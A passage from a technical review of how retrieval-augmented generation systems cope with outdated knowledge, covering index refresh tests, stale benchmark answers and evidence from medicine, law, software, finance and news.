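Faruk and Abdullah (2026), in *Quantifying the Intrusiveness of Retrofitting Retrieval-Augmented Generation onto Legacy Software Systems*, planted 40 test entries in a small application whose index checked for changes every two seconds. Entries took an average of 911 milliseconds to enter the index, close to the one second expected with that interval. One of the 40 entered the index but ranked 12th in the search for it, outside the top ten, so it never counted as retrievable. A monitor that checked only the index would have recorded it as a success. A fuller test would also change the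 planted fact and then delete it, searching for the old value after each step, because orphaned chunks and old cached answers show up only then.

Derived records need their own dates. *ChurnBench* (2026) observes that a rule for replacing old facts can't refresh a precomputed total or a cache, because neither is stored as a single fact. A system can record when it wrote each summary and which document versions it used, then flag the summary when any of those documents changes. This check would still miss the merger of Brantick and Lowmoor, which changed none of the documents behind the old summaries.

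Checking a register of replacements seems the simplest method, and it works well while the register is complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested what happens when it is incomplete. They wrote answers that cited 48 replaced internet standards and had four language models review them. Each model saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and the new standard. When the models also saw a correct register entry, each caught 47 or 48 of the 48 errors. The researchers then removed half the replacements from the register, so that it listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 errors each model caught.

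| Reviewing model | No register | Incomplete register | Incomplete register with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

All four models did better with no register than with an incomplete one. When warned that the register was incomplete, all but Gemma caught most of the problems they had missed, but false alarms also returned. With the warning, GPT-5.5 objected to 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced, compared with none without it. It may be better to look documents up with ordinary code and have the model review the texts separately, without seeing the register.

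Once a system is live, a score can also change because the language model doing the scoring is inconsistent. *Re:CAP* (2026) therefore measures how much its scores vary between identical runs. If nothing else in the system has changed, a score change larger than this variation points to a change in retrieval, such as an index refresh or a shift in the documents, but doesn't show whether that change was for the worse.

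### Test questions that have gone out of date

*RAGOps* (2025) describes running tests whenever the data changes, using the old questions plus new ones for the new material. But the answers to the old questions can go stale too. The SelfAware question set, released in 2023, still gives China as the most populated country in the world, so a system that correctly answers "India" is marked wrong.

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular question sets. They picked out the questions whose answers can change, looked up the current answers online in July 2025, and compared them with the official ones. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer but was marked wrong because it didn't match the official one.

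| Question set | Released | Official answers out of date | GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 37% | 20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 64% | 17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 24% | 24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 37% | 23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 28% | 22% |

These percentages cover only questions whose answers can change, so the effect on a whole benchmark is smaller. They are also rough, since people who checked a sample of the "current" answers against the search results found about one in ten wrong. The figure for BoolQ is hard to believe, because its questions have yes-or-no answers and even random guesses would disagree with the official answers only half the time. GPT-4o-mini also helped extract the current answers, which may have made its own answers look more up to date than they were.

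For RAG, the most important problem is that an outdated test can give a higher score to an outdated knowledge base. BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, and many of the passages are as old as the official answers. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched the current answers 2.7 percentage points more often than the official ones. With the passages, they matched the official answers 12.2 points more often than the current ones. If a quarter of the official answers are out of date, a system that answers every question correctly as of today scores 75%, while one whose knowledge base was frozen on the day of the test's release could score 100%.

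Some benchmark answers contradicted their own source from the start. Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia contradicted the answers to 4.0% of the questions in AmbigQA, a set designed to have unambiguous answers. In FEVEROUS, a collection of claims to check against Wikipedia, other Wikipedia text contradicted 7.3% of the claims labelled as supported.

Newer tests also go out of date eventually. The "current" answers in HoH date from 2024, and some will have changed since. An operator can store each test answer with its source and the period for which it holds, and check it on the same schedule as the documents. When a system's answer disagrees with the test answer, it makes sense to check the test answer's date first.

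## How reliable are these systems in fields where facts change quickly?

A document store that is two years out of date may serve a historian well but mislead a doctor. The harm depends on how facts in the field change, whether anyone announces the changes, and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer are. Much of the published evidence comes from tests of language models without retrieval, which show how much a system needs current documents but not how well it would use them.

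### Medicine

Medical advice changes as new trials come in and professional bodies revise their guidelines. Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 16,501 reviews by Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 questions more than once and changed its verdict on 512 of them, a third. In 2011, for example, its reviewers wanted larger trials before judging whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help a little, at the risk of more resistant bacteria.

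Vladika and colleagues put those 512 questions to eight language models without retrieval. The models gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing would do so a third of the time, because there were only three possible verdicts (supported, refuted or not enough information). Retrieving the abstract of the first result from PubMed, a database of medical papers, raised F1 by 3 to 16 points for the five models they tried, though the best still reached only 42 out of 100.

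For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about guidelines that the issuing organisation had revised. Each question offers the current recommendation, an older one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know". Without retrieval, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the older one 15% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at a model's training cutoff, perhaps because fewer texts repeat recent advice.

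The researchers then gave two models tools for searching medical literature and the web. They also asked about the older guidelines, naming the year, as someone reviewing a past treatment might.

| Model and search tools | Correct on current guideline | Correct on older guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without retrieval | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
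| GPT-5 without retrieval | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

(GPT-5's 79.7% is higher than the 71% above, apparently because this comparison leaves out invalid and "I don't know" answers.)

On current guidelines, search helped GPT-5 with one set of tools and hurt it slightly with the other. The best combination got only about half of the older guidelines right. Guan and colleagues describe one failure in which the system found the right guideline, but a web search added conflicting documents.

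Those systems could at least look for the current guideline. Models can do much worse when retrieval supplies only an old one. Ahmed and colleagues found poisoning rates of up to 91% in medicine, the highest of their four fields, when the prompt instructed models to follow the document. Models' memory is also less reliable soon after a change. In the same study, models without documents answered nearly every question about long-settled reversals correctly, but on recent reversals GPT-4o answered only 76% correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 87%.

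Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, tested retrieval from a mixture of old and new research. They asked five open models standard questions about medicines, such as how to take them and what side effects to expect. For each question, they gave the models five research abstracts from a collection spanning 1975 to 2025, then compared the answers with official Australian patient leaflets. Word overlap with the leaflets was about 12% lower when the models received the most contradictory abstracts instead of those most similar to the question, according to the paper's results table (the text gives 18.2%). It was also about 9% lower with the least contradictory abstracts, so most of the loss seems to come from less relevant abstracts and only a little from contradictions. Word overlap is a crude test of medical advice, since a single wrong dose barely changes it.

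Current guidelines from different bodies can also disagree. *ARCagent* (2026), which deals with ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome), proposes storing every guideline, current or superseded, and detecting conflicts as part of retrieval.

### Retracted papers

A retraction tells readers to stop relying on a paper, but copies of the paper often don't include the notice. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) reports a search for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of research papers used to train language models. The collection contained about a third of them. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The study examined training data, but a knowledge base built from the same collection would also lack this information.

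An operator can close most of that gap by checking a public catalogue such as OpenAlex, which flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers looked up there in the same study.

Chatbots have often missed retractions. *AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with one question about each of 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. DeepSeek's low number may reflect difficulty identifying which paper a question concerned, rather than caution, because ChatGPT was the best at this.

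*Dead Science Walking* (2026) cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers and never mentioned the problem. The paper proposes scoring research assistants by

1 − (retracted works cited as support without a warning / all works cited as support)

An answer that relies on one retracted paper among ten sources would score 0.9, even if its main conclusion came from that paper. The score is therefore more useful for comparing systems on disputed topics than as a pass mark.

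A system that relies on an old guideline or a retracted trial can lead a patient to a treatment that doctors have abandoned, and its answer may read exactly like good advice.

### Law

Legislatures amend statutes with effect from fixed dates, and higher courts overrule earlier decisions. But the newest text is often the wrong one, because judges usually apply the law that was in force when the events in a case took place. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 51% cite law that has since changed.

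In a 2014 case, a woman claimed her dead sister's lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court rejected her claim because the statute didn't list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model that used the current statute wrongly answered that she was entitled to the money.

To measure this effect, the researchers gave 13 open-weight models 1,670 questions drawn from real court decisions. In one test, the models received the sections of law the court had relied on, either as they stood at the time of the decision or as they stand today. In another, the models searched for the sections themselves. A panel of language models graded the answers on the 0-to-10 scale that Thai bar examiners use. The table shows how many more points the models scored with the law in force at the time of the decision than with today's law.

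| Change to the cited law since the decision | Exact sections supplied | Model searches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Amended | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Repealed | 0.79 | 0.47 |

The figure for amended law averages two groups of questions. For 331 of them, the amendment had changed only the wording, such as replacing "the man and the woman" with "each spouse" in a rule about dividing property on divorce, and today's text did not lower scores. For the other 428, the amendment had changed the rule, and today's text lowered scores by 0.45 points. The length of an edit is only a rough guide to its importance, since one amendment to the Bankruptcy Act changed the answer by altering a single cross-reference.

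Searching produced smaller gains because it found only 48% of the right sections, even in the historical index, and because some models hardly searched. Muse Glimmer, which searched often, gained 1.51 points on repealed law.

These losses are small compared with the models' other weaknesses, since the best of the 13 scored only 5.75 even when given the right text. But the stronger models lost more when given the wrong version, probably because they made better use of what they read. Claude Fable 5.1 led a second test of 33 models, scoring 7.40 without retrieval and 7.78 with a search of the law in force. The researchers didn't test how much it would lose with today's text.

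Checking citations wouldn't expose the error, because the models named the right section but relied on the wrong version of it. When today's text lowered the score by 0.45, the measure of whether models cited the right sections fell by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Akarajaradwong and colleagues found that none of 53 legal benchmarks graded models on which version of the law they used. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) argues that a legal test should specify in advance the target date and the period when each provision was valid.

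### Filtering statutes by date

Retrieving up-to-date statutes helps models answer questions about current law. *Legal-R1* (2026) reports that retrieval with re-ranking raised scores on 364 of 500 questions asking for the text of Chinese laws. On one of these questions, a model without retrieval recited an old version of a consumer law that lacked the current clause on personal information.

Questions about the past also require selecting the right version from the store. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests this with 312 questions about German statutes, written by a language model and checked by legal experts. Some depend on amendments made after a model's training, and others on a version that no longer applies. In one question, a police officer orders a blood test from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. That was unlawful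 then, but an amendment that August would have allowed it.

Their retrieval system reads the date in the question and removes every version of a provision that wasn't in force on that date. It then finds relevant provisions either by embedding search or by having the model choose from the statute's table of contents. The table below shows how often the legal outcome was fully correct on questions about a single provision, with ranges covering the two search methods.

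| Model and type of question | No retrieval | Web search | Store filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, law changed after training | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, law changed after training | 24% | 63% | 83–87% |
| GPT-5.2, older version applies | 50% | 47% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older version applies | 35% | 64% | 79–81% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, older version applies | 37% | 40% | 44–50% |

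Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model could reach the right outcome by luck. On the new amendments, GPT-5.1's reasoning was fully correct in 0% of answers without retrieval, 3% with web search and 46–50% with the date-filtered store. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers removed the date filter for a subset of questions.

The test conditions favoured the store because every question contained a date that a simple program could extract, and the questions were based on the same kind of versioned statutes that the system searched. A client who describes a dispute without saying when it happened would be harder to help.

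In another question, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. At the time, the law capped the auditor's liability at €1 million, but the cap is now €1.5 million. A system that used the current text would overstate the amount the company could claim by €200,000.

### Overruled precedents

Statutes often come with dates of validity, but a court's decision stays in the law reports after a later court overrules it. To warn users, a system must identify which decisions have been overruled. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can extract this information. The test involved no retrieval. Each model received the full text of a US Supreme Court opinion that overruled an earlier case and had to name the earlier case.

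Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly for 73% of the 236 pairs of cases and GPT-5 for 71%. An answer counted as correct only if it named every overruled case. One model's answer for *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), for instance, was marked wrong because it named only one of the two decisions that *Payne* overruled. GPT-5 scored 82% on opinions from 1954 onwards but 35% on the 17 from before 1882.

The researchers also named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one. GPT-5 correctly confirmed this for 75% of pairs but wrongly denied it for 55 pairs. An operator who had used GPT-5 to compile a register of overruled cases would have left about a quarter of them marked as good law. Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed only 42% and answered "unknown" for 131 pairs. Newer models may well do better.

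### Software

Software developers rename functions, retire interfaces and move features to other packages. In *Still Fresh?*, Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026) tested how much such changes affect FreshStack, a retrieval benchmark built from programmers' questions. They took 203 questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, and compared copies of ten related code repositories from October 2024 and October 2025. Over that year, the main LangChain repository shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628.

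A language model had broken the original answers into 640 key facts, and the researchers found a supporting document in the 2025 copy for all but one. By this measure, 202 of the 203 questions were still answerable. Much of the supporting material had moved. LangChain's main repository supplied 51% of it in 2024 and 25% in 2025, while other projects, such as LlamaIndex, supplied more than before.

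The ranking of retrieval systems also stayed mostly the same. Of the 91 pairs among 14 systems, only one switched order on the share of supporting documents found in the top 50 results, and about 14 switched order on how many of the key facts the top 20 results covered.

The study shows that a benchmark can remain usable after a large reorganisation of its documents if researchers judge the documents again, and that change doesn't always remove the information people need. But "answerable" means only that the new files support the facts in the old answers. LlamaIndex's code could support a fact from a 2024 answer even if that fact is useless to someone running the latest LangChain. Each test also used the matching copy of the repositories, so the study doesn't measure what happens when a system answers today's questions from last year's files.

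Other evidence also suggests that outdated information causes fewer problems in software than in other fields. Software had the lowest poisoning rates in most of the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, and in CIPBench many edits to functions left search results unchanged. Outdated answers about code are also often easy to notice because the program stops with an error. An old security setting is more dangerous because the program may still run normally.

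### Finance

One refresh schedule can't suit both share prices and companies' annual reports. A share price can change every second, while an annual report stays the same after publication, though the next report replaces it as the latest and a restatement can correct its figures.

The half-lives that Mansoor and colleagues measured for web pages give a rough idea of the difference. Putting them into Cho and Garcia-Molina's freshness formula gives the share of time that a stored copy would match its source:

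| Pages behind questions about | Half-life | Daily refresh | Hourly refresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores and prices | 3 hours | 18% | 89% |
| Financial and other news | 15 hours | 60% | 98% |
| Companies and policies | 16 days | 98% | 99.9% |

The true figures would be better, since the half-lives also reflect cosmetic edits. Even so, a nightly refresh is clearly too infrequent for prices, which a system should fetch when someone asks for them.

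The earlier tests on company documents, ECT-QA and the caching test by Zeng and Jin, start after the new document has reached the system, so they don't measure the delay between publication and the first correct answer. That delay can cost a trader money. If a stored share price of $50 is 2% too low, buying 10,000 shares costs $10,000 more than expected.

### News and live web search

A developing news story can change several times in an afternoon, so an index that updates overnight is of little use for it. Live web search doesn't guarantee current pages either.

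Suppose a minister resigns at noon and someone asks an assistant about her at 12:05. The assistant queries a search company's index, which stores each page as it was when a crawler last fetched it. The index's copy of a news site's front page may be minutes old, while its copy of the ministry's staff page may be a week old. Hundreds of articles that were accurate when published before noon still describe her as the minister, and they match the question well. If the assistant caches searches for an hour and another user asked the same question at 11:50, it may reuse those results without contacting the search engine.

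The model adds further risks. It may answer from its training data without searching, or it may read only the titles and short extracts in the search results, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in the PayPal case.

Such failures were uncommon in the study by Walters and colleagues, so live search solves most of the problem for simple questions about recent changes. But at the model's 93.5% accuracy, someone who asks 20 such questions a day would average more than one wrong answer a day. Questions about a story that is still unfolding are presumably harder, because its sources don't yet agree.

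In the German law test, the benefit of web search varied greatly between models. For amendments that came after training, web search raised Claude Sonnet 3.7's correct outcomes from 24% to 63% but GPT-5.1's only from 40% to 47%. GPT-5.1 applied the right version of the law in 17% of its answers with web search, compared with about 74% with the dated store. Both models could answer without searching, so some failures may have come from not searching.

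Live search also tends to favour current information. On questions where an older version of a law applied, answers with web search scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for events after October 2014 than for earlier ones. Prior and colleagues found no significant difference without retrieval or with the dated store. They suggest that search engines return the current statute even when the question is about the past. For news, returning current information is usually helpful, but it could mislead someone who wants to know what officials were saying on a particular day.

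Most outdated news merely leaves a reader misinformed. The exceptions can be serious, as when someone fleeing a wildfire receives last night's evacuation map.

### A working system with daily updates

*A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that staff use at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility in Illinois. The system searches about 140,000 documents, including logbook entries, maintenance requests, technical reports and chat messages.

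Once a day, a program compares each record's hash with the one from the previous run. It fetches only the new and changed records, updates the vector index, keyword index and knowledge graph, and removes deleted records. The work depends on how much has changed that day, not on the size of the collection. The system doesn't index live instrument readings and instead fetches them when someone asks.

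Under this arrangement, the index may not yet contain log entries from the current shift, which a technician may need when dealing with a fault.

During a two-month deployment, the system handled an average of eight questions a day. In a 50-question test, its most complete version recovered 70.3% of the essential facts, compared with 63.8% for keyword search. The test used a frozen copy of the documents, so it measures how well the system retrieves and combines them, but not whether the daily updates keep its answers current.

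### What makes staleness worse?

| Field | Typical speed of change | Notice that something has been replaced | Dates | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Years for most guidelines | New guidelines and retractions, often separate from the old text | Publication date, often no end date | Possible injury |
| Law | Irregular, but from a fixed day | Amending acts and overruling decisions | Often exact for statutes | A lost claim or case |
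| Software | Weeks to months | Release notes and deprecation warnings | Version numbers are often more useful | Often a visible failure |
| Finance | Seconds for prices, months for filings | New filings and restatements | Usually exact | Money |
| News | Minutes to days | Corrections, often only on the original page | Publication date | Usually a misinformed reader |

Stored documents go stale more often when facts change quickly, but this risk is also the easiest to foresee. Designers know that share prices move, so they will plan for it. A medical knowledge base, by contrast, may be right for years, so its operator has little reason to check it in the week when a guideline changes.

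An explicit notice that a text is no longer valid helps only if the system connects the notice to that text. When German statutes carried the dates of each version, filtering by those dates doubled GPT-5.1's correct outcomes. Retractions are just as explicit, but most of the sampled retracted papers in peS2o had lost all trace of the retraction. Medical guidelines often have a publication date but no end date.

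The harm an error does can matter more than how often errors occur. With a neutral prompt, outdated text turned 16% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct software answers wrong and 30% of its correct medical ones. If each answer depends on one passage, and 10% of the passages in a software store and 1% of those in a medical store are outdated, the software store would spoil 1.6% of otherwise correct answers and the medical store 0.3%. The medical store would still do more harm overall if its average error were more than about five times as harmful.
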